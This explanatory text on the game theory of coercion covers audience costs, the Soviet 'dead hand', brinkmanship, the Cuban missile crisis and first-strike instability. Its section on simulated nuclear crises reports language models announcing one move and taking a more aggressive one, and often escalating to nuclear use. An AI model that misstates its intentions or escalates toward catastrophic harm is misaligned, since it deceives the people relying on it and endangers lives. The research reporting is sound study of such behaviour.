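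Suppose a leader's approval is 60% if he stays out of a conflict, 50% if he makes a threat, and 45% if he then backs down. The usual comparison, between staying out and backing down, gives an audience cost of 15 points. But the leader lost 10 of those points by making the threat and can't regain them by fighting, so only the other 5 give him a reason to carry it out.

Leaders also lose votes by fighting. A leader who has made a threat can no longer stay out of the dispute and must choose between retreat and war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimated the consequences of backing down relative to all the other options. They found that audience costs can be large compared with the approval a leader loses by going to war, but only in some circumstances. Where war is the more unpopular choice, the threat loses much of its credibility.

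A leader can also reduce audience costs by explaining a retreat. In survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, these costs fell sharply when the president cited new information that made backing down prudent. Partisan loyalty seems to protect leaders less than one might expect. *Is There a Trump Effect*, an experiment run during the 2016 US presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

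A survey scenario explicitly tells the respondent about the broken threat, whereas news coverage of a real crisis may not. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) also suggests that, because people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, the experiments may measure that dislike and reveal little about concern for the country's reputation abroad.

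Even a real audience cost cannot work as a signal if the other side doesn't notice it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested whether 1,404 Americans would notice such a cost in October 2025. Respondents read that a foreign country was disputing the presence of an American base in a neighbouring state. In some versions, the foreign country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In others, he made no threat. Respondents judged whether the leader's own people would approve of how he handled the situation.

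The empty threat lowered the approval respondents expected by 28.6 percentage points. The drop was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before respondents learned the outcome, the threat had also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a target can recognise audience costs, but not the idea that democracies have an advantage. However, the respondents were members of the public, and Takei and colleagues note that experienced leaders seem to rely more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals.

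### What happened in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for evidence that publics punish leaders who back down from threats. They chose cases because they should favour the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum. They found no clear case of what would have been the most telling evidence, a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through.

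The Suez crisis of 1956 came closest to a direct test. After Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France gave it twelve hours to accept their troops along the waterway. Egypt refused, so Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force. They withdrew within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, suffered little for this at home. In September, 49% of British respondents had opposed sending such an ultimatum and 34% had supported it. Just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

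Democracy made Eden's threat less believable. The Labour Party opposed the use of force from the start. An adviser to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, recalled that Nasser dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war after seeing film of a huge anti-war rally in London. This fits the political scientist Kenneth Schultz's argument that a democracy's threats are believable when the opposition supports them.

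One could object that Eden had partly carried out his threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that, in the theory, a token use of force should increase the penalty for giving up. Their reply is fair, but Suez mainly shows what happens when the public dislikes a threat from the beginning. A public that had wanted to retake the canal by force might have reacted differently.

Voters might have punished President Jimmy Carter over the Iran hostage crisis even if he had never made a threat, so it is hard to tell whether making one hurt him. Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979. At first most Americans opposed military solutions, but by January 58% thought that Carter should have taken stronger action. He threatened force only in April, and lost the election that autumn. Snyder and Borghard argue that voters punished him for the weakness of his policy in general, since the public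 had turned hawkish before he did.

They also found that leaders seldom try to bind themselves. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's older study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that committed a previously uncommitted state. Governments warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and means open. A vague threat is less convincing, but it lets a leader learn how far the other side will go before deciding whether to fight.

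The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs*, which examines great-power crises including the Eastern Crisis of the 1870s and the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that democratic leaders avoid public threats that would make it hard to back down, and that opponents take little notice of such threats when leaders do make them. Slantchev finds these claims hard to reconcile, because leaders have no need to avoid threats that don't bind them, and it would be odd for opponents to keep ignoring threats that do. He thinks there is much better evidence that leaders avoid binding threats than that opponents ignore them.

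One of Trachtenberg's own cases fits the theory. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling with his threats. Although Germany was not a democracy, his government then suffered serious political damage at home for accepting a humiliating outcome.

Audience costs probably exist, but they rarely decide a crisis, because leaders who fear them keep their threats vague. They may still affect how many crises begin. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimates that higher audience costs make a state more willing to start disputes, because it expects to do better in them, but also make other states less willing to challenge it. It finds that higher audience costs would, on balance, lead to more peace.

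### Taking the decision out of the leader's hands

A leader who expects to hesitate can try to make hesitation irrelevant. One way is to station a tripwire force, a small body of troops in the path of an attack. Schelling described the American garrison in West Berlin as such a force. It could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

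Even with a tripwire, however, a government must still decide whether to respond. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021) argue that small deployments often fail to deter. An attacker may be able to seize what it wants before help arrives, and a government that has lost a few hundred soldiers is not obliged to start a major war over them.

Nuclear retaliation is the purest case of this problem. Once an enemy's missiles have landed, launching one's own saves nobody, and the people with authority to launch may be dead. One response is to threaten to raise the risk of war without choosing war outright. Another was the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often known as the "dead hand".

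Accounts of the Soviet system conflict, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreement over whether it was ever fully deployed. In most versions, the system would alert the Soviet General Staff when it detected a nuclear attack and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike the United States. An enemy could then no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership. Leaders who trust such a system might also have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they expect retaliation to follow even if they wait and are killed.

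The device can only deter people who know about it, though. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and it became widely known in the West only when the American analyst Bruce Blair wrote about it in 1993. During the Cold War it could therefore have reassured Soviet leaders, but it could hardly have deterred the United States. Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* had satirized the mistake of keeping such a device secret.

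Announcing the device may not be enough either, because a state could claim to have an automatic system when it has none, or keep a secret way to switch it off. It could prove its claim by letting the rival inspect the system, but the rival would then also learn how to disable it.

### False alarms and the use of AI

The other danger is a launch by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

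Simple arithmetic shows why doubt was reasonable. If real attacks come once in a thousand years on average and false alarms once in twenty, only about one alarm in fifty is real, however good the sensors are at detecting actual missiles. An automatic system that lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1% to 0.2% still makes nuclear war more likely if its yearly chance of launching by mistake is above 0.8%.

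Keeping a person in the chain between warning and retaliation may weaken deterrence very little. If a rival would gain 10 from a surprise attack and lose 100 from retaliation, it loses on average whenever the chance of retaliation is above one in ten. The rival would still expect to lose if an officer passed on a genuine warning only half the time, and that officer may stop most of the false alarms. This suggests that full automation adds little deterrence for a state whose forces and commanders would probably survive an attack.

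AI could make such systems more capable without removing the danger. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a warning algorithm largely on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. An adversary might hack it or feed it false signals. If governments trusted it completely, they might cut the number of watch officers. Those who remained might develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for errors, and believe a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed.

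Horowitz also gives reasons to think these fears are exaggerated. Armed forces want their weapons to work and test them heavily. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, much as they dislike making binding threats in public. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. Britain, France, the United States and China have said they will keep AI out of the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control these decisions.

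These statements are easier for a state to make if it has a secure second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. In Horowitz's view, how much risk states take with AI will depend mainly on how confident they are in those forces. A government that fears losing its missiles and its leaders in the first minutes has the strongest reason to automate, and it may also have the least time to check a warning.

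Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They cite the dead hand as a precedent and suggest that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also say artificial general intelligence might let countries make binding commitments, which would help them coerce as well as cooperate.

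### The chain-store paradox

The remaining way to make a threat believable is to have carried out similar threats before. An incumbent may lose money by fighting an entrant in one market and still profit overall if other potential entrants are watching. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) found that backward induction seems to rule out this strategy.

A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to enter, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in each town are:

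| | Chain store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would accommodate an entrant, and the competitor enters. A fight in the 19th town could not change what happens in the 20th, so the store accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the store earns 40 in total.

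Yet a store that fought the first two entrants, and so deterred the next fifteen, would earn 81 even if it accommodated the last three. Selten accepted the logic of the induction but found deterrence more convincing as practical advice, so he called the result a paradox.

Two 1982 papers resolved it by making competitors slightly unsure of the store's preferences: *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Suppose competitors think there is a small chance that the store is "tough", meaning that it prefers to fight. An ordinary store can then gain by imitating a tough one.

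Suppose two towns are left, the chance that the store is tough is 0.3, and a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. If an ordinary store never fought in the first of these towns, a fight there would show that the store was tough and keep the last competitor out, so an ordinary store would want to fight. If an ordinary store always fought there, a fight would reveal nothing. The last competitor would still put the chance that the store is tough at 0.3 and enter, so the ordinary store would gain nothing by fighting.

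In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore fights with probability 3/7. After a fight, the last competitor thinks the store is equally likely to be tough or ordinary, so it is indifferent between entering and staying out. It stays out two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to make fighting worthwhile for an ordinary store. The chance of a fight in the first of the two towns is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. This is above a half, so the competitor there stays out, even though it thinks the store is probably ordinary.

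Each additional town halves the chance of the store being tough that is needed to keep a competitor out. That chance must exceed 1/2 with one town left, 1/4 with two, and only 1/1,024 with ten. If competitors put the chance at one in a thousand, the first eleven of the 20 stay out. The reputation weakens towards the end, when the store has less future business to protect.

A reputation may therefore have most of its effect where no fight occurs. The model also assumes that the towns are alike, so a store that is tough in one is tough in all. Disputes between states are much less alike, and rivals know that a government that gives way over a distant island may still fight for its capital.

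### Do governments judge threats by past conduct?

Daryl Press (2005), in *Calculating Credibility*, concluded that leaders mostly don't judge an opponent's threats by whether it carried out earlier ones. He studied how German leaders assessed Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British leaders assessed Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. In his account, leaders in a crisis looked at the current balance of power and how much the other side had at stake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew.

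In *Revisiting Reputation*, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) answered with a statistical study of disputes between states, which found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. They also argued that the records of a crisis are poor evidence of the effects of reputation. A state with a strong reputation may never be challenged, just as most competitors in the chain-store model stay out. Leaders debating a threat in a crisis have already taken the other side's past conduct into account, and that conduct may also have shaped their view of what the other side cares about.

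This is a good reply to case studies of crises, but the statistics have a weakness too. Countries may back down because they are weak or have little at stake, and others may challenge them for the same reasons. Researchers can control for military strength, but it is harder to measure how much a government cares about an issue.

Press and his critics were partly asking different questions. His evidence is about how leaders judge a threat once a crisis is under way, while theirs is about who gets challenged in the first place, so both findings could be true. If so, backing down may invite further challenges, but a government that fights over something trivial to impress its rivals can't count on them to believe its next threat, especially if that threat concerns a different kind of dispute or the balance of power has changed.

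## Threatening a risk of war when choosing war would be irrational

A public pledge or a record of carrying out threats doesn't make it rational to start a nuclear war against a rival that can retaliate. Suppose a government wants its rival to leave a disputed island. The government values the island at 10 and would lose 90 in a nuclear war. If the rival stays, the government would rather lose the island than attack, so the rival can ignore a threat to attack. Yet nuclear powers pressured each other during the Cold War, and sometimes one gave way.

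A state that can't credibly threaten to start a war can still threaten to do something that might lead to one. Schelling explained this tactic, which strategists call brinkmanship, in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. For example, the state can put its forces on alert, or send ships and aircraft close to the rival's, where a nervous officer might open fire.

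Schelling later compared threatening a risk of war to two climbers arguing at the edge of a crevasse while roped together, an example retold in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would pull both down. But one can step closer to the edge, where either might slip. A similar example on History News Network uses probability to divide a threat too large to believe into smaller ones that the other side can take seriously.

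The threatener must control the level of risk, but not whether the disaster happens. If the threatener could always prevent the disaster at the last moment, the rival would expect it to do so and would have nothing to fear. If the threatener had no influence over the risk, it could not raise the risk to apply pressure or lower it in return for a concession.

### How much risk is worth running

Suppose that the government above can back down, which is worth 0, or stand firm. It expects the rival to yield if it stands firm, but there is a probability *p* that war breaks out first. Standing firm is then worth (1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 90, or 10 − 100*p*. This is better than backing down only if *p* is below 10%, which is the government's critical risk. In general, the critical risk is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the loss from war, so with a stake of 30 it would be 25%.

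The limit is lower if the rival might not yield. If there is only an even chance that the rival will yield, and the government would otherwise back down itself, standing firm is worthwhile only while the risk of war is below about 5%.

The critical risk measures a side's resolve. If each side knew the other's critical risk, the side with the lower one would expect to give up first and would have no reason to run any risk before doing so.

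### Why uncertainty leads to escalation

From the late 1980s, the political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models. In these, states take turns either to back down or to increase the danger, without knowing how resolute the other side is. A small crisis with the same structure shows what can happen. Backing down is worth 0, and a disaster costs each side 90, whichever side's action causes it. Each step adds a further risk:

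| Step | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| A challenges | 2% |
| B resists | 8% |
| A escalates | 12% |
| B escalates | 20% |

B's stake is 20, so its critical risk is about 18%, and A knows this. B doesn't know whether A is irresolute, with a stake of 10 and a critical risk of 10%, or resolute, with a stake of 60 and a critical risk of 40%.

B will never take the last step, because a 20% risk is above its limit. A resolute A can therefore win by escalating, but the 12% risk is too high for an irresolute A. If B knew that A was irresolute, it would resist any challenge, so A would not make one. If B knew that A was resolute, it would back down immediately. Either way, the risk would not go above 2%.

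Now suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. If B resists, an irresolute A will back down, but a resolute A will escalate, and B will have run two risks for nothing. Resisting is worth about −3 on average, so B backs down. An irresolute A can count on this, so it challenges too, and it wins even though B would accept nearly twice as much risk as it would.

If B instead thinks there is an 80% chance that A is irresolute, an irresolute A bluffs only some of the time, for the same reason that the ordinary chain store did not always fight. In equilibrium, it challenges about 38% of the time, and B resists slightly less than half of all challenges. Almost 8% of challenges then end in disaster, compared with 2% when B knows whether A is resolute.

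In Powell's models, too, states escalate because they are uncertain about each other's resolve, and the more resolute side doesn't always prevail, since the outcome also depends on what each side believes.

In most such models, military strength plays almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, changed this by letting the challenger choose how much force to use. More force puts more pressure on the defender but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. He found that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. This makes sense because a resolute defender will probably fight, and the challenger must then run the risk its own force creates.

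*Threading the Needle* (2025) also starts from this trade-off between power and risk. It argues that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if, among other conditions, the challenger has a limited military option that can succeed without more escalation than the challenger wants.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy considered an air strike, perhaps followed by an invasion, but chose a naval blockade. The blockade could not remove the missiles that had already arrived, but it was less likely to start a war immediately, and Kennedy could still order an attack later.

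Both leaders had little control over the remaining risk. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The danger of losing control clearly pushed both leaders towards a settlement, as Schelling's theory suggests. It is less clear that either was skilfully manipulating the risk, because by the end both were trying to reduce it, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate for the lost plane.

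According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. For his critical risk to be one in three, removing the missiles would have to be worth half as much to him as avoiding the war. If he meant nuclear war, it is hard to believe he knowingly accepted those odds to remove the missiles. He may have meant any war with the Soviet Union, or realised only afterwards how great the danger had been.

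The settlement also included promises. Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba, and his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. *Credible Commitments* claims that threats generally work best for deterrence and promises for compellence. Kennedy used both threats and promises to try to compel a withdrawal.

A threat is weaker without assurance. In the first example, a side that backed down got 0, so it would stand firm at any risk up to 10%. Suppose it expects its rival to take advantage of its retreat, which makes backing down worth −20. Standing firm is still worth 10 − 100*p*, so the critical risk rises to 30%. The threatener must therefore convince its target that the danger will fall after a concession, which is difficult if the threatener no longer fully controls its own ships and pilots.

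### Does a larger nuclear arsenal help?

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. It also had stronger conventional forces around Cuba and may have cared more about the outcome, so this case can't show whether nuclear superiority decided it. Researchers have looked for an answer in larger sets of cases.

Kroenig (2013) argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that a state with the larger arsenal can run a greater risk in brinkmanship because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. If superiority reduced the damage from war from 90 to 60 in the first example, the critical risk would rise from 10% to about 14%. But if it reduced the damage from 900 to 880, the critical risk would stay at about 1.1%. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that superiority would spare their country a large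 share of the damage.

His data covered 52 nuclear crisis dyads, or pairs of states facing each other in a crisis. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that the superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. This large effect comes from a small number of cases, which are not fully independent because a crisis involving three nuclear powers can produce more than one dyad.

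In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied over 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to do something, and found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other threats. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory and that using them as punishment would damage the punishing state's own interests, although they may still be useful for deterrence.

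The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Kroenig compared nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear states. A larger arsenal might help in a crisis between two nuclear powers even if nuclear weapons are generally of little use for making demands.

Selection effects could also bias both findings, because states choose which disputes to enter and when to make threats. Suppose a nuclear state wants a concession in each of 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other side gives in before any threat is made. The nuclear state makes threats in the other 40 and succeeds in 10, or 25%. In another 100 disputes, a state without nuclear weapons gets early concessions in 20, makes threats in the other 80 and succeeds in 24, or 30%. Comparing only the success rates of threats would make nuclear weapons look useless, even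 though the nuclear state got its way 70 times and the other state 44 times.

Selection can bias Kroenig's comparison. The data will understate the value of superiority if weaker states enter nuclear crises only when they care a great deal about the outcome, and overstate it if stronger states choose crises they already expect to win.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's result held when they tried to account for selection. But Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies still don't handle selection adequately, and that both camps have drawn conclusions their evidence doesn't support. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev question in *Survivability Not Superiority* whether arsenal size is the right measure, rather than whether the weapons could survive an attack.

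### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Simulations let researchers rerun a crisis with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports simulations in which large language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

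In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action, including a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it more severe, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

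Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. When the stakes were low, 84% of Claude's actions matched its announcements, but in the middle of the scale 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

Payne reports that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies this figure to nuclear threats instead. Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the scale. Two of the higher options are threats to attack cities, so the count may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

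All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war, much like the disasters Schelling had in mind.

Threats rarely made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and even less often after actual nuclear use (Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

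The rules probably explain part of this. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and threats to attack cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The instructions also encouraged action. In one scenario, they said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation than Payne did, using a different game. At first they gave their AI players no fixed goals and let them describe moves in their own words. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference.

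Rates also depend on what researchers count. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models separate multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, but the highest rate for nuclear use alone was 1.9%.

These figures are far lower than Payne's. Much of the gap, though probably not all of it, may come from his longer games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it at least once. With a 10% chance per decision, the share would be about 96%.

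Models can also be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same launch decision after an identical series of events, changing only the language of the prompt. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

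Such games are therefore more useful for finding out what changes a model's behaviour than for predicting what it would do in a real crisis. Deadlines had a particularly strong effect in Payne's study. GPT-5.2 reached his threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the two effects.

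The games are even weaker evidence about human leaders. Tong Zhao, a Princeton University researcher quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Brinkmanship works only on players who fear the disaster. If a model loses nothing in a simulated war, its critical risk is 100%, so no amount of danger gives it a reason to back down.

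## Why an advantage in striking first can make peace unstable

In brinkmanship, war comes by accident, but a government that prefers peace may also attack on purpose because it fears what will happen if it waits. Fearon compares two such states to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can commit himself to leaving the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word for fear of later punishment, but that fear doesn't restrain a gunslinger who can kill the only person who would punish him.

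### When no division is safe

In the earlier bargaining model, A had the same chance of winning whoever attacked first. Now suppose that A wins with probability *f* if it strikes first, and with a lower probability *s* if B does. War costs *a* for A and *b* for B. In peace, A gets a share *x* of the territory and B gets the rest.

Attacking is worth *f* − *a* to A, so A keeps the peace only if *x* is at least that large. If B attacks, it wins with probability 1 − *s*, so attacking is worth 1 − *s* − *b* to B. It keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least that large, which means that *x* can't be more than *s* + *b*. A division can satisfy both sides only if *f* − *a* is no greater than *s* + *b*, or in other words if

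*f* − *s* ≤ *a* + *b*.

The left side is the difference that striking first makes to the odds, and the right side is the two sides' combined cost of war. With costs of 0.1 each, three cases look like this:

| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

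In the last row no division is safe, although some would still be better for both sides than war. If A had a 0.55 chance of winning when both attacked at once, that war would be worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. Giving A 0.55 of the territory and B 0.45 would leave each of them 0.1 better off. But A could get 0.6 by attacking a peaceful B, and B could get 0.5 by attacking a peaceful A. Each would also rather attack than wait to be attacked, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A treaty wouldn't help, because both sides would have a reason to break it.

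People also use "offensive advantage" in two other senses, and Fearon shows that neither creates this problem. In the first, an attacker loses fewer lives and resources than a defender. That narrows the bargaining range but can't close it, as long as the attacker still loses some. In the second, military technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival would then find war more frightening, and the range might even widen.

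Even if a first-strike advantage leaves some divisions that both sides prefer to war, it makes other causes of war more dangerous. Suppose each side overestimates its own chance of winning by 0.06. In the first row, each would insist on at least 0.46, and they could still agree. In the second row, each would insist on at least 0.51, and no division gives both that much. A similar problem arises when a prize is hard to divide. If a river border would leave A with 0.58 of the territory, both sides could accept it in the first row but not in the second.

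Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages contribute to war mostly in this indirect way, and Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* likewise says they rarely outweigh the costs of fighting. One reason to agree is that military technology changes slowly. The European powers had been at peace with the same weapons before the crisis of July 1914, so the weapons alone can hardly have made every settlement impossible.

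### How fear can feed on itself

In the second row, peace is possible, but it depends on what each side expects. If the territory is split equally and a simultaneous attack gives each side an even chance, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.45 |
| A attacks | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Neither side wants to attack a rival that will wait, but each would attack if it expected to be attacked. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

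Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side came to fear the other's fear. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to.

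Fearon was sceptical. If both states prefer peace and know this about each other, they should be able to say so and wait. He also cites Powell, who argued that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. The objection is good when each side knows what the other wants, but weaker when each thinks the other might be a real aggressor. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) calls a model of this second case the Hobbesian trap.

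Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to each of two governments, and war subtracts 0.2 from each side's payoff, whoever wins. A side that strikes first wins with probability 0.8, and if both strike at once, each has an even chance of winning. An attacker also suffers a political loss, and only the attacker knows its size. The loss is equally likely to be any of ten values: 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and so on up to 0.27.

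A government with a cost of 0.09 gets 0.51 from attacking a peaceful rival, so it attacks whatever it expects the rival to do. A government with a cost of 0.11 would get only 0.49, so it would wait if it were sure of peace. But its rival has a one-in-ten chance of being the type that always attacks. Waiting is then worth 0.45 on average and attacking 0.46, so it attacks. Now two types in ten attack, which leads a government with a cost of 0.13 to attack as well. The same reasoning applies to each remaining type in turn until all ten attack, even though nine of them would have kept the peace if they had been sure their rival would too.

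This result is sensitive to small changes in the costs. If the nine higher costs were each greater by 0.02, a one-in-ten chance of meeting an aggressor would not be enough to make the next type attack, and those nine could keep the peace with each other. They would still all attack if each expected the others to. So a few governments that are certain to attack can cause a war, but only if there are always others nearly ready to join them.

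Baliga and Sjöström describe several ways to avoid war. If governments have to mobilise before they can attack, and can see each other doing it, a government can show that it is peaceful by not mobilising. In the example, the most reluctant government would get an average payoff of 0.45 by staying unmobilised, compared with 0.03 from the war it expects if everyone mobilises. Staying unmobilised leaves it defenceless if the rival is an aggressor, so the gamble gets worse as aggressors become more common.

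Talking can also help, even though aggressors can lie. In one equilibrium, the governments most reluctant to fight exchange friendly messages and keep the peace. Aggressors also send friendly messages, but then attack. Governments in between send hostile messages, because they mainly want to know what the other side will do. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the hope behind such talks with a speech from Xenophon's history, in which a Greek commander asked the Persians to meet in person to end their mutual suspicion. The Persian governor, Tissaphernes, responded warmly, invited the Greek generals back and had them killed.

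### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

Fear can cause war even when neither government suspects the other of being an aggressor. The possibility that they may see the same situation slightly differently is enough. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, call this strategic risk. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and a single attack ends the peace for good. Lasting peace is worth *P* to each group. Attacking a peaceful rival is worth *F*, attacking at the same time as the rival is worth *W*, and waiting while the rival attacks is worth *S*, with *F* > *W* > *S*.

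If both sides know all the payoffs exactly, they can keep the peace as long as *P* is at least *F*. Each only has to resist what Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the predatory motive, the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour. *S* doesn't matter, because neither side expects the other to attack.

Now suppose each side gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of how valuable peace is at the moment, and attacks if the reading is too low. A side whose reading is right at the borderline knows that the rival's reading is about as likely to be below its own as above it. It therefore has to allow for roughly even odds of an attack. Waiting is then worth the average of *P* and *S*, and attacking is worth the average of *F* and *W*. Peace survives only if

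*P* − *F* > *W* − *S*.

The right-hand side is the preemptive motive, the gain from attacking a rival that is going to attack anyway. Surprisingly, the condition still applies when the readings are almost perfectly accurate, because the borderline side is still unsure which of the two readings is lower, however small the gap between them.

The condition changes what weapons do. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each side, and both sides have the same weapons:

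| | Light weapons | Heavier weapons | Weapons that destroy both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first (*F*) | 7 | 6 | −90 |
| Both strike (*W*) | 4 | 3 | −95 |
| Rival strikes first (*S*) | 2 | −2 | −96 |
| Loss from breaking the peace (*P* − *F*) | 3 | 4 | 100 |
| Gain from preempting (*W* − *S*) | 2 | 5 | 1 |

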